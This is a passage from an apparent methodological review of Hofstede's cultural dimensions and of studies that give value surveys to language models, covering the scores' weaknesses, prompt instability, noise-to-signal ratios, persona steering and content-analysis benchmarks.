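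Minkov has a stake in this result, since some of the literature now calls the revised version the Minkov-Hofstede model. However, the two large data sets are independent of each other, and nobody has produced a comparably large survey in which the two dimensions reappear. The Culture Factor took part in the survey behind Minkov's revision, yet it still publishes Hofstede's scores for both dimensions. An analyst who downloads all six scores for a country gets two that have failed their largest recent tests, and cannot tell from the numbers which two they are.

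The merger of power distance with individualism is a less serious problem, because it does not make the power distance scores wrong. Hofstede knew that the two dimensions were correlated and separated them for conceptual reasons. But their scores are not independent evidence. Suppose a researcher finds that a model's stories for collectivist countries contain both more family loyalty and more deference to fathers, and reports that the model matches the scores on two dimensions. The second match adds little to the first, because countries that score high on one dimension usually score low on the other.

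Flexibility versus monumentalism contrasts cultures that prize adaptability and self-improvement with cultures that prize consistency, fixed values and pride. East Asian societies are at the flexible end, and Latin American and African societies are at the monumentalist end. The Culture Factor publishes scores for this dimension under the old name of long-term orientation, so an analyst who uses them should check a text for pride and self-improvement at least as much as for thrift.

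Minkov's individualism has problems too. One of its seven questions is about arriving on time, which he treats as a sign of respect for people outside one's own group. He and his co-authors admitted that they had not measured this part of the concept convincingly. The scores for 47 of the 102 countries come instead from three questions about whether homosexuality, abortion and divorce are justifiable. The two sources give slightly different results, with the Netherlands the most individualistic country by the first and Sweden by the second. An analyst studying how characters treat their parents should know which source a country's score comes from, because views on abortion are at best an indirect sign of how adult children and their parents get along.

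The strongest support for the individualism dimension is that research groups using different questions and samples have repeatedly found similar results. Minkov's scores, for example, agree closely with those of the GLOBE Project and Schwartz. Hofstede's original scores correlate less strongly with the later measures (0.70 to 0.79 in the *Online Supplementary Materials* to the study by Akaliyski and colleagues), but that is respectable for data from around 1970.

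The differences are also systematic. A December 2025 study by Akaliyski and colleagues found that Hofstede's scores substantially overestimate individualism in English-speaking countries and collectivism in East Asia. Komisarof and Akaliyski observe that Japan was slightly more individualistic than the median country in Hofstede's own ranking. Yet the individualism chapter of the 2001 edition of *Culture's Consequences* mentions Japan 40 times and almost always links it with collectivism.

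In a test for stereotypes, a model that writes Americans as lone achievers and East Asians as dutiful members of a group will match the old scores well, partly because the model and the scores share an error. A more accurate model would look worse on the test because it would match the scores less closely.

### How much of the variation lies between countries

Hofstede conceded that nations are not the best units for studying culture, but thought them better than nothing because they are usually the only units with data. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, measured how much is lost by using nations. They pooled 558 studies that had used Hofstede's framework and found that about 80 per cent of the variation in values lay within countries.

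Estimates based on individuals' answers are lower still. In *Fashion Founded on a Flaw*, McSweeney (2013) cites Hofstede's statement that nationality accounted for 4.2 per cent of the total variation in his data. He also cites a review by Daphna Oyserman and colleagues, in which country explained 1.2 per cent of the differences in individualism between people.

An example with two countries shows what such percentages mean. One is a standard deviation above the average country on individualism, and the other is a standard deviation below it. If people's values follow a bell curve within each country, and country accounts for 20 per cent of the variation, a random person from the more collectivist country will be more individualistic than a random person from the other about 24 per cent of the time. If country accounts for 4.2 per cent, this happens about 38 per cent of the time. It would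 happen 50 per cent of the time if the countries did not differ at all.

These findings don't rule out ranking countries, since averages can be precise even when individuals vary enormously. If differences between countries account for 4.2 per cent of the variation among individuals, then with the 50 respondents per country that the manual recommends, roughly 69 per cent of the variation in country means would reflect real differences and the rest would be sampling error. With 400 respondents per country, the real share would be about 95 per cent. The low percentages do refute a different claim, that nationality is the main influence on a person's values. Country scores couldn't support that claim anyway, because drawing conclusions about individuals from country averages is the ecological fallacy.

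Values vary widely within countries, which is a serious problem when national scores are applied to a text set in one region or class. According to Komisarof and Akaliyski, younger and better-educated people, women and residents of large cities tend to express more individualistic values than older and less-educated people, men and rural residents. The Culture Factor reports that white Americans score as more individualistic than Hispanic Americans. *Individualism–Collectivism Differences Across 60 Russian Regions* maps such differences within one country, using a survey of 18,768 people. In Quartz's *Why you shouldn’t identify your colleagues with their home country*, Taras maintains that income predicts a person's values better than nationality does. The article adds that a Chinese lawyer and an American lawyer may therefore be similarly individualistic.

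Nisha's family keeps a shop in Ahmedabad, but India's published power distance score comes from IBM employees, who were much closer to the top of Indian society. Gujarati shopkeepers may defer to their fathers more or less than those employees did, and a researcher cannot tell which from the score. If the researcher also requested a story about a family of engineers in Bengaluru, the model might make both daughters equally obedient. The researcher could not use the country score to judge whether that was a mistake, because the same score applies to both families. A survey researcher may have had no better unit than the nation, but someone analysing a story often has one, since the request or the story usually specifies a city, a trade or a religion.

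### Whether old scores still hold

The IBM answers are more than fifty years old, and values have changed since. Hofstede responded that countries change in parallel. If they all become more individualistic by the same amount, their order and the gaps between them stay the same, so the change does not affect comparative scores.

van Hoorn, Maseland and Beugelsdijk (2021), in *Are Scores on Hofstede's Dimensions of National Culture Stable over Time?*, summarise a test of this claim that they first published in 2015. They rebuilt Hofstede's dimensions from World Values Survey questions and calculated them separately for two generations. On average, scores for individualism and indulgence had risen and scores for power distance had fallen. But countries had hardly moved relative to one another, and the distances between pairs of countries were generally stable.

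Changes in the same direction also appear over a longer period. In *Cultures change. So what?*, Gert Jan Hofstede describes a 2018 study by Sjoerd Beugelsdijk and Christian Welzel, *Dimensions and Dynamics of National Culture*, which compared generations from over 100 countries. The study found that individualism and indulgence rose across the twentieth century, while power distance and long-term orientation fell.

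A known weakness of comparing generations is that some of the older people's values may come from their age rather than their generation, which makes the size of the change uncertain. The finding about countries' relative positions is less affected, because ageing probably influences answers in a similar way in most countries.

A more important limitation is that van Hoorn and colleagues used new questions and nationally representative data. They showed that countries' relative positions on those measures are stable, but this cannot correct a score that was wrong when Hofstede first published it. Not everyone accepts that change has been parallel, either. According to Komisarof and Akaliyski, contemporary scholars largely agree on certain faults in the original individualism scores, including uneven change since the 1970s. Replications have also matched Hofstede's scores less closely over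 time. In *cultures change distance remains*, van Hoorn and colleagues say they have grown uneasy about how others sometimes cite their stability study.

On balance, the age of the data matters less for comparing two very different countries than for describing one country today. It also rules out comparisons between periods. Stories set in Ahmedabad in 1975 and 2026 would be compared with the same Indian score, although the research on generations suggests that the 2026 heroine is more likely to take the job.

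### Uses the scores can and cannot bear

Despite these faults, a common scale still has an advantage over informed impressions. Komisarof, an American who had lived in Japan for 27 years, finds it plainly more collectivist than the United States. Akaliyski, an Eastern European who has lived in Japan for two years and in seven other countries, finds it far more individualistic than people tend to assume. They wrote an article together and still could not agree. Surveys of both populations give both sides the same evidence, including about people neither of them would ever meet, although they do not end the argument.

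An analyst can also use the scores to make testable predictions. Minkov's individualism scores correlate at 0.70 or more with national measures of clean government, gender equality, income per head and innovation, so they do carry information about how societies work. Before reading any of a model's stories, an analyst could use these scores to predict that its stories for one country will contain more personal choice than its stories for another, and then check whether they do.

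The best-supported use of the scores is comparing average individualism across many texts for countries whose recent scores are far apart, such as Sweden and Pakistan. A prediction is safer if the GLOBE Project's and Schwartz's measures also support it. If the measures rank two countries differently, as they do for Japan and the United States, they don't provide a sound prediction to test. The Culture Factor's current scores for those two countries, 62 and 60, are also too close for their order to mean much.

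An analyst can use power distance in the same kind of comparison, as long as they do not count it as separate confirmation. Uncertainty avoidance and masculinity can still suggest themes to look for, such as anxiety about the unknown or open rivalry at work, but neither has a reliable country ranking to compare the results with. The Culture Factor's rule of thumb that a score above 50 is high is not a usable standard either, because the scores only show how countries compare with one another.

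Even a good comparison can show only whether the stories differ in the expected direction, because no formula converts a 40-point gap in individualism into the number of daughters who should leave home in a hundred stories. If the Swedish and Pakistani stories turn out alike, the analyst has good reason to suspect that the model is writing one plot for both countries. But if they differ in the expected direction, the analyst cannot tell from the scores whether the model has the difference about right or is exaggerating it several times over.

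## Giving the survey to a language model and checking the answers

In 2023, Masoud and colleagues set out the Cultural Alignment Test, a procedure for giving Hofstede's questionnaire to a language model and comparing the results with country scores. Later studies have mostly repeated its steps with more models and countries. The procedure is quick and cheap; Asseri and Asseri paid about US$5.50 for their 288,000 answers. It is harder to tell whether the scores describe the model or only reflect how the researcher asked the questions.

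### The Cultural Alignment Test

Masoud and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which newer models have since replaced. They gave each model the 24 value questions of the VSM 2013 one at a time. They asked each question five times, each time with a different seed (a number that fixes the random choices a model makes while generating text), and averaged the five answers.

The researchers tried two ways of getting national profiles of the United States, China and the Arab countries from each model. In the first, they used a persona prompt in English. In the second, they left out the persona and asked the questions in English, Chinese or Arabic, so that the language stood for the country. They then used the VSM formulas to convert each set of answers into six indexes. Because the constants behind the published scores are unknown, they checked only whether a model put the three places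 in the same order as Hofstede's scores do.

They measured agreement with Kendall's tau. If there are no ties, tau is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Three countries make three pairs, so a model that gets two right and one wrong has a tau of (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Tau ranges from −1 for a fully reversed order to 1 for a perfect one. The table shows the averages over the dimensions.

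| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language stands for the country | −0.06 | 0.11 | not tested |
| Persona prompt in English | −0.39 | 0.11 | −0.73 |

Masoud and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 adapted best, particularly to China, which it ranked correctly on four of the six dimensions. It misplaced the United States and the Arab countries on all six. But ranking only three countries is a weak test. Ordering them at random on six independent dimensions would give an average correlation of zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.26, so GPT-4's 0.11 is no better than guessing. Random ordering would also misplace any given country two times out of three, which matches the three models' average error of 67 per cent for China. Only Llama 2's correlation of −0.73 is hard to attribute to chance, and it means that the model tended to reverse the correct order.

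The model's settings also affected the results. Temperature and top-p control how freely a model picks less likely words. When the researchers varied them for GPT-3.5, their own default combination gave the worst match with the published scores.

Using a language to stand for a country also has problems. When Asseri and Asseri gave JEV no persona and switched from English to Arabic, its answers moved in the Saudi direction on only one of the six dimensions in their main design. A language also doesn't identify a single country, since people in Lagos and Singapore both write to chatbots in English. A test in several languages can show whether a model treats users differently depending on the language they write in, but that is a separate question from whether it can represent a country.

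### Larger tests and the pull towards the middle

Nicholas Sukiennik and colleagues ran the survey on a larger scale for *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*. Five American and five Chinese models answered as an average person from each of 20 countries, in each of 20 languages. The scores bunched near the middle of almost every dimension, whatever the country. The models' scores were closest to the published ones for India, but only because India's published scores are close to the global average, so a model that gave the same middling answers for every country would also match India closely.

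To correct for this, Sukiennik and colleagues calculated a deviation ratio by dividing a country's distance from the average of all 20 countries by the models' distance from that country's published scores. If a country lies 20 points from that average and the models' scores for it are 10 points off, the ratio is 2. If the models had simply returned the average, they would have been 20 points off, and the ratio would be 1.

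A model that does not adapt to the country at all gets a ratio of 1, and by that standard the results are poor. The United States reached 1.99 and Germany 1.13, while Japan, India and Spain were barely above 1. The other 15 countries ranged from 0.98 for the Philippines down to 0.59 for Bangladesh. For those countries, the models would have been more accurate if they had returned the global average every time instead of trying to answer as people who live there. China was one of them, at 0.87, and even the Chinese models matched the United States better than China.

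In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) compared the scores of eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1, with those of six countries. Without a persona prompt, five of the eight were closest to the United States. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were closest to Iran. This is hard to accept as a finding about Iranian values and may have the same cause as India's good result. Persona prompts reduced the total distance for seven of the eight models, but not for every country. When told to answer as French people, all eight scored closer to the United States than to France, by an average of 72 points summed over the six dimensions.

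Bram Bulté and Ayla Rigouts Terryn's *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) has the broadest data. It tests ten models in 11 languages on 63 questions from Hofstede's survey and the World Values Survey. The models answered most questions fairly neutrally but took progressive positions on some topics, such as social tolerance. Their answers leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Naming a country in the prompt did more to bring the answers closer to that country's values than prompting in its language. Doing both worked no better than naming the country in an English prompt.

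The Culture Factor, the consultancy that publishes the country scores, has run its own tests with a 42-question instrument called the Culture Compass. In its *AI Meets Culture*, first published in December 2023, ChatGPT played a typical person from each of several countries. None of its scores came close to those of the country it was playing. Its average answers were nearest to Canada's, but its Canadian persona answered quite differently from all the others. When the testers first explained the six dimensions at length for a Finnish persona, the answers became more extreme but no more accurate. Google's Gemini Advanced did somewhat better in the company's later test. It was worst at playing Americans and Canadians, who were sometimes caricatures, and even without those two its scores were on average more than 20 points off.

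These tests are weak evidence by themselves. The Culture Factor sells cultural advice, so it has an interest in finding that chatbots are bad at it. The Culture Compass is also designed for individuals, and a real Canadian could easily score 20 points away from Canada's score. The tests still add one useful detail, which is that ChatGPT never chose a neutral answer, whereas the academic studies found scores bunched in the middle. Either the models or the questionnaires differed, and we can't tell which from the published results.

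### One answer can move a score by 40 points

If one person in a sample of 50 changes one answer by one step, an index moves by at most 0.8 points. A model that gives the same answer every time is in effect a sample of one, so a one-step change in its answer moves the index by the question's full weight of 25, 35 or 40 points.

Suppose a model playing a woman from Ahmedabad answers that having a job her family respects is "very important", but answers "of moderate importance" when the prompt is slightly different. That one changed answer raises the model's individualism index by 35 points, more than half of the 66-point difference between the published scores of Saudi Arabia and the United States.

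Larger jumps occur in practice. Masoud and colleagues compared two versions of Llama 2, one trained further on English conversations and the other on Chinese ones. They asked both versions to take the role of a Chinese person and say how often they were happy. The English version answered "usually" and the Chinese version "never". These answers are three steps apart on a question with a weight of 40. If each version answered the same way every time, this question alone would put their indulgence scores 120 points apart, more than the range of about 100 points that country scores normally cover.

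Repeating the survey does not solve the problem. JEV's most likely answer was the same in all 30 repetitions for at least 83 per cent of the prompts in each of Asseri and Asseri's designs. Luther and Brown ran each survey 50 times, the sample size that the VSM manual recommends, and set the temperature to its maximum so that the answers would vary as they do among people. But people's answers vary because they have different ages, jobs and upbringings, while a model's answers vary at high temperature because it picks words more randomly. The 50 runs are therefore repeated answers from one respondent, useful for measuring how consistent the model is but not how much French people disagree with one another.

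The averages still depended on very few questions. In Luther and Brown's data, the mean answers to ten of the 24 questions varied by less than 1.05 points across all models and personas, and most of the difference on each dimension came from one or two questions. They counted a model as strongly aligned with a country if its scores differed from the country's by an average of at most 15 points per dimension, or 90 in total. GPT-5 qualified for the United States with a total of 87, so moving its mean answer to a single question one step on the answer scale in the wrong direction would have disqualified it.

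Some models report how probable each answer is, which helps with scoring. If a model gives "very important" (2) a probability of 60 per cent and "of moderate importance" (3) 40 per cent, a researcher can record the weighted average, 2.4, instead of 2. A small change in the prompt then produces a small change in the score. Asseri and Asseri scored JEV this way.

### Choosing constants that fit

The choice of constants can also determine which model appears to match Hofstede's scores best. In *CulturePark*, Li, Teney and colleagues (2024) had chatbots play people from different cultures and discuss questions from value surveys. They used 41,000 samples from these conversations to train versions of GPT-3.5 for eight cultures, and reported that these models matched Hofstede's scores much better than GPT-4 did. To turn answers into scores, they "selected proper C" for the constants and anchored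 the answers to Hofstede's older data. They then measured the straight-line distance between the models' scores and Hofstede's.

Anchoring requires new answers from people in a country that already has a score, and answers from a model playing an Arab can't substitute for them. A researcher who sets the constants so that the model's answers fit the published Arab scores has assumed part of what the test was meant to measure.

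In a hypothetical example, one model reproduces the differences between three countries perfectly, while another gives the same answers for all three.

| | Country A | Country B | Country C | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published scores | 80 | 50 | 20 | |
| Model with the right differences, constant 0 | 30 | 0 | −30 | 50 |
| Model that ignores the country, constant 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
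| Model with the right differences, constant 50 | 80 | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| Model that ignores the country, constant 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

The model that ignores the country looks better with a constant of 0 and much worse with a constant of 50. If the researcher could choose a separate constant for each country, that model would match all three scores perfectly. Readers of such a study therefore need to know which constants the researchers used, and whether they used the same ones for every model and country.

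Li and colleagues also used the VSM 2013 to test how well 24 people had learned about a culture by talking to a chatbot. They measured the distance between the participants' answers and that culture's published scores. The average distance was 176 for those who had used the new models and 216 for those who had used GPT-4. Only two people learned about each culture with each kind of model, so a change of one or two points on a few questions could have accounted for much of the difference.

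### Whether the answers stay the same

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested three assumptions that studies of this kind rely on. Stability means that a model's answers do not depend on trivial features of the prompt. Extrapolability means that if a model matches a culture on some topics, it will match it on others. Steerability means that a prompt can make a model represent a given culture. The tests covered five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

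To test the stability of the models' answers, they used 180 opinion questions with data from 15 countries. They reversed the order of the answer options, or had the models reply with the words of an option instead of its number. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a third of a step on a four-point question. An analyst who compared two studies with different formats could mistake an effect of the format for a difference between cultures.

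The researchers also tested the models' preferences without asking the models to state them. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models rated the letters as if hiring. Asking the models for reasons before the rating had a very large effect on their preference between long-term and short-term letters (0.77 on the researchers' measure) and almost none on power distance (0.015). Because stability differs this much between dimensions, testing one gives little information about another.

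Khan and colleagues used the VSM to test extrapolability. They grouped 65 countries by their scores on all six dimensions, and then by their scores on fewer. With only one or two dimensions, the groups matched the full grouping hardly better than chance, for both human and model scores. Weak matches are to be expected, because Hofstede's dimensions are supposed to measure different things. Still, a model that scores like Americans on individualism may not resemble them in anything else.

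The models did worst on steerability. When given a persona prompt, their answers were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as the answers of people in different countries were from one another. A prompt that the researchers optimised with examples of human answers reduced this to 1.94 times. Khan and colleagues conclude that people from another country represent a population better than a model prompted to answer as that population.

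Part of this gap probably comes from comparing averages with single answers. If the mean answer is 2.4 in one country and 2.7 in another, their means differ by 0.3. A model that plays someone from the first country and gives the nearest whole number, 2, is 0.4 from that country's mean. A real person from that country would often be even further from it. This may explain much of the 1.94 but can hardly explain the 6.14.

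In a last experiment, Khan and colleagues re-examined a claim by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. GPT-4o did show such preferences when it had to choose. When it could also answer "no preference", it gave that answer in every comparison. Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that the preferences came from the design of the question. But GPT-4o may have learned that the neutral answer is acceptable and give it when it can, so the experiment does not show that GPT-4o has no such preferences. It does show that a researcher could get either result by adding or removing one option.

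### Comparing noise with signal

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, offer a way to measure how serious such instability is for a particular model and question. Their noise-to-signal ratio is

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

where σ stands for a standard deviation. To get σ_seed, they put the same question to the model ten times with different seeds. For σ_prompt, they used 30 versions of the instruction before the question, in a neutral, a friendly or a combative tone. The denominator, σ_culture, is the spread of the average answers of all the models in the study. If the ratio is above 1, the model's own fluctuations are larger than the typical difference between models.

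For example, GPT-4o answered a question about happiness on a scale from 1 to 4. Its σ_seed was 0.32, the value that ten answers would give if nine agreed and the other was one step away. Its σ_prompt was 0.38, about what 29 usable answers would give if five were one step away from the rest. The spread between models was 0.59. The ratio is (0.32 + 0.38)/0.59, or 1.19, so this question cannot reliably distinguish GPT-4o from the average model.

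Nguyen and Ahmad tested 12 models on ten questions. Refusals made the ratio impossible to calculate for three of the 120 model-question pairs, and the ratio was above 1 for 49 of the other 117. GPT-4o failed on six questions and the smaller GPT-4o-mini failed on two, so a larger model was not necessarily steadier.

Adding the two kinds of noise is the harshest way to combine them. If they are independent, the usual method is to add their squares and take the square root, which lowers GPT-4o's ratio on happiness from 1.19 to 0.84. With this method, about 37 pairs in the published values, nearly a third, are still above 1.

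The result does not carry over directly to Hofstede's dimensions. The ten questions come from the Inglehart-Welzel map and cover matters such as God, abortion and trust, and the VSM's questions about jobs and bosses may not be equally noisy. The signal is also the spread between models, not between countries. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark paper that compares ways of measuring models' values, points out that the threshold therefore depends on which models are in the study. With the same noise of 0.70, GPT-4o's ratio would fall to 0.70 if the other models disagreed enough to raise the spread to 1.0. To find out whether a model's French and Japanese personas differ reliably, a researcher would need to divide the noise by the difference between personas or countries instead.

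Changing only the tone of the instruction moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the Inglehart-Welzel map, as far as some countries are from each other, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.1. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave an answer that differed from its first under 25 of 29 other versions of the instruction, though mostly by a small amount on the ten-point scale.

Models also refuse to answer some questions. Llama 3.1-8B never gave a usable answer about homosexuality or abortion under any of the 30 instructions, and AceGPT-7B, a model developed for Arabic, gave none about national pride. Nguyen and Ahmad left these answers out because counting repeated refusals as identical answers would make the model look perfectly reliable. The VSM's long-term orientation index also uses a question on national pride. In the Cultural Alignment Test, the English version of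 Llama 2 refused to answer it for China and the Arab countries, and Masoud and colleagues give no long-term orientation result for that model.

Rewording a question to avoid refusals can make the results worse. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" instead of how important God is, the median ratio for that question rose from 0.95 to 1.45.

### What survives the noise

The best-supported finding is that models without a persona lean towards the values of Western countries. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map were in its self-expression half, including four developed in China. Nguyen and Ahmad suspect that asking every question in English may be partly responsible. But *LLMs and Cultural Values* found a similar lean in 11 languages, and studies using Hofstede's questions also found it. Asseri and Asseri tried 16 combinations of language and request design,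 and in 15 of them JEV's answers without a persona were closer to the answers of its American personas than to those of its Saudi personas.

"Western" is a loose description, since Japan is among the four countries in *LLMs and Cultural Values*. The evidence also does not support attributing a model's values to one country. GPT-4 was nearest to Iran in one study and ChatGPT to Canada in another, and the nearest country depends on the constants, the questions and the list of countries. "GPT-5 has American values" is a much stronger claim than "GPT-5's answers were closer to the American scores than to the other five countries' scores".

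Differences between two personas are also steadier than either persona's position. If a researcher has the same model answer the same questions as an American and as a Saudi, subtracting one persona's scores from the other's removes the constants and any format effect that is the same for both. Asseri and Asseri varied the request in eight ways, for example by reversing the options or describing the respondent in the third person. In all eight, the difference between JEV's Saudi and American personas was in broadly the same direction as the difference between the countries' published scores.

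The size of the difference was less certain, and a model can get the direction right while still making large errors. Suppose the published scores for two countries differ by 60 points on individualism and not at all on long-term orientation, while a model's personas differ by 60 and 40. The model covers 100 per cent of the published difference, but it also adds a false difference two-thirds as large. In English in the main design, JEV covered 87 per cent of the published difference, but its total error was 62 per cent of that difference's size. Most of the error came from long-term orientation, where JEV scored the Saudi personas lower than the American ones, although Saudi Arabia scores higher in Hofstede's data.

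Personas have to match in everything except nationality, just as survey samples do. An elderly Saudi persona scored 58 points lower on individualism than a young one, a gap nearly as large as the one between the nationalities. Comparing a "Saudi grandfather" with an "American student" would therefore mostly measure the effect of age on JEV's answers. Adding details also weakened the effect of nationality. In English, personas with only a country reproduced 96 per cent of the published difference, compared with 85 per cent for those that also had a gender and an age group.

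### Checks before reporting a score

Most of the necessary checks take little extra work, because they only require more runs. The researcher should fix the prompts, models and comparison in advance, and Khan and colleagues recommend registering them publicly, so that nobody can choose the version with the best result afterwards. The questions should keep their official wording. The prompts should include at least one version with the options in reverse order and one in a different tone, and the report should give the result for each version as well as the average.

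Nguyen and Ahmad advise leaving out any question with a noise-to-signal ratio above 1. This works for a long questionnaire, but each VSM dimension has only four questions, and the formula needs all of them. If one question is too noisy or the model refuses to answer it, the researcher has to report that dimension as not measured. Filling in the middle answer, 3, would add an answer the model never gave, and the formula would multiply it by up to 40.

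It also helps to compare the real model with an imaginary one that gives the same answers for every country. If the real model's persona prompts do not do better than this baseline, a small distance from the published scores is not evidence that the prompts work. This happened for 15 of the 20 countries in Sukiennik and colleagues' study. Where people's own answers to the VSM 2013 exist, they are a better target than the published scores.

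To see how to interpret repeated runs, suppose a researcher has a model answer the survey as a Swede and as a Pakistani with five versions of the prompt, and subtracts the Pakistani index from the Swedish one each time.

| Version of the prompt | Individualism | Power distance |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone, reply with a number | 70 | −35 |
| Options in reverse order | 35 | 10 |
| Friendly tone | 105 | 0 |
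| Combative tone | 35 | −25 |
| Reply with the words of the option | 70 | 25 |

The Swedish persona is more individualistic in all five versions, so the researcher can report the direction of the difference and a range of 35 to 105 points. For power distance, the sign of the difference changes with the prompt. A researcher who used only the neutral version would have reported that the model's answers showed Pakistan as more hierarchical by 35 points, but asking the model to answer with the words of the option would have led to the opposite conclusion.

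## Scoring statements and advice on the dimensions

People ask chatbots for opinions and advice far more often than they ask them to fill in questionnaires. To place those answers on Hofstede's dimensions, someone has to read each one and decide which dimension it concerns and which end it favours. Marketing researchers and psychologists used this method, called content analysis, on advertisements and websites long before language models existed. It has worked much better for some dimensions than for others.

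### Coding advertisements and websites by hand

A content analysis starts with a codebook, which defines each category the researcher wants to count and gives examples. Two or more coders read the same texts separately and record which categories they find. The researcher checks that the coders agree, counts how often each category occurs in each country's texts, and compares the counts with the country scores.

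Albers-Miller and Gelb (1996), in *Business Advertising*, compared the appeals used in advertisements from 11 countries. An appeal is the value or wish that an advertisement uses to sell something. Richard Pollay had identified the appeals they used as categories, such as status, safety and independence. If advertising mirrors culture, countries with high power distance should have more advertisements that promise status.

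The counts mean little unless the coders agree, but some agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders look for an appeal to family in 100 advertisements. Both find it in 30, neither finds it in 50, and each finds it in 10 that the other does not mark. They agree on 80 per cent. But each has marked 40 advertisements, and two people marking 40 at random would agree, on average, on 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 52 per cent. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

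The best evidence that coding can detect national differences is Morling and Lamoreaux's meta-analysis *Measuring Culture Outside the Head* (2008), which pooled studies of cultural products (public, tangible representations of a culture, such as advertisements and popular texts). Products from Western countries, mostly the United States, were more individualistic and less collectivistic than products from countries such as Korea, Japan, China and Mexico. The differences were larger than those an earlier meta-analysis had found in people's descriptions of themselves.

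Other psychologists have noticed the same gap between what people report and what they make or do. *People quasi-randomly assigned to farm rice are more collectivistic than people assigned to farm wheat* avoids questionnaires because self-report scales have failed to find East-West differences in collectivism that behavioural measures find reliably. This gap complicates the disagreement about Japan, because Minkov's newer survey-based individualism scores put Japan slightly above the United States, while Japanese cultural products were on the collectivist side of Morling and Lamoreaux's comparison. Other texts may be more relevant than surveys for judging a text.

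Their result concerns only individualism, though, and countries that researchers had chosen because they expected a contrast. Results for other dimensions have been weaker. Begu (2008), in *Are U.S. and French Cultural Differences Reflected in Advertising Appeals?*, used print magazines to test eight of the relationships that Albers-Miller and Gelb's work had suggested for power distance and uncertainty avoidance. Only three held up, although France scores far above the United States on both dimensions. *Cultural congruence of Websites*, a study of Honda's sites, lists eight papers whose authors all concluded that websites do not reflect uncertainty avoidance. That dimension also fails in large surveys, so the coders may not be to blame. According to the same study, many researchers ignored the industries in their samples. If one country's sample has more banks and another's more toy shops,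 the banks' cautious tone can look like a national trait.

It is also unclear whether advertisements express their audience's values. According to *Culture and Business*, one of the first cross-cultural studies found that American advertisements stressed personal success and Korean ones family and harmony, and that each audience found its own kind more persuasive. But Pollay and Gallagher, in *Advertising and cultural values*, found only a low correlation between the values in advertisements and those of the population. *Cultural Meaning, Advertising, and National Culture*, which used the GLOBE Project's scores for four countries, found that only some appeals followed the national differences. Advertisements and novels can appeal to people by offering something different from how they live, such as relaxation for people who work too much or stories about rebels for people who obey their parents.

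Counting words by computer avoids disagreements between coders. In *Are societies becoming more self-centric?*, Golubickis, Jalalian and colleagues (2026) measured the share of words such as "I" and "mine" in 2,000 hit songs, the annual top tens from 1970 to 2019 in Hong Kong, Japan, Germany and the United States. The share rose in the two Western countries but not in Japan or Hong Kong. It was also higher overall in the Western songs, although the difference between the United States and Japan narrowly missed statistical significance. The overall level is hard to interpret because Japanese and Chinese speakers can often leave out the pronoun. The statistical model adjusted for language, but language and country largely coincide. The trends within each place are easier to interpret because its grammar hardly changed in fifty years.

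### Forcing a choice between two options

*CDEval* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives every question two possible answers, one for each end of a dimension. This fixes the codes in advance, whereas content analysts code a text after it is written. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and research students from the team checked them. The benchmark has 2,953 questions covering all six dimensions and seven areas of life, such as family, work and the arts.

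Between 1 November and 1 December 2023, the researchers put the questions to 17 models, all now obsolete. They used three wordings and two orders of the options, and calculated how often each model chose a given end of each dimension. Most models tended to choose equality over hierarchy, cooperation over competition, long-term planning over short-term reward, and enjoyment over restraint. They scored near the middle on individualism and uncertainty avoidance. But the models differed, with GPT-4 choosing the hierarchical option 24 per cent of the time and the Chinese model Baichuan2-13B choosing it 54 per cent of the time.

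An average near the middle can hide clear preferences on particular topics. GPT-4 scored 40 per cent for uncertainty avoidance overall, but it chose the cautious option in 59 per cent of questions about wellness and only 27 per cent of those about family. It was also more individualistic about lifestyle (62 per cent) than about work (44 per cent). A benchmark with more questions about work would have made the same model look more collectivist.

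Wang and colleagues compared the models with countries by dividing the country scores by 100. All the models they compared were closer to the average of rich Western countries than to the average of the rest, and GPT-3.5 was closest to the United States whether they asked in English, German or Chinese. But the United States' score of 40 for power distance does not mean that 40 per cent of Americans would choose the hierarchical option. If GPT-4 had written milder hierarchical options, such as asking a supervisor's advice instead of obeying without question, models would probably have chosen them more often and so moved closer to high-scoring countries without any change in their values. The models' resemblance to a country is therefore much less certain than their preference for equality over hierarchy, which is a real result, at least for these questions.

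In the same paper, Wang and colleagues ran a small experiment that is more relevant to generated text. They gave GPT-4 ten questions from each dimension without the answer options. In five-sixths of its answers, GPT-4 described both sides and favoured neither, so most of the values the benchmark had measured did not appear when it could answer freely. Khan and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4o's preferences disappeared once it had a neutral option.

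### Advice for people in 36 countries

In *How Well Do LLMs Represent Values Across Cultures?* (2024, revised August 2025), Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues used requests for advice that sound more like a real user's. They prepared 50 for each dimension except indulgence, 250 in all. They wrote all the individualism requests and ten for each of the other four dimensions, then used GPT-3.5 to produce the rest from those. Every request ended with an instruction to choose a side. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, answered for 36 countries. One version used a persona prompt in English, with an instruction to imagine being "proudly and thoroughly" from the country. In the other, the request was in the country's language and did not name the country.

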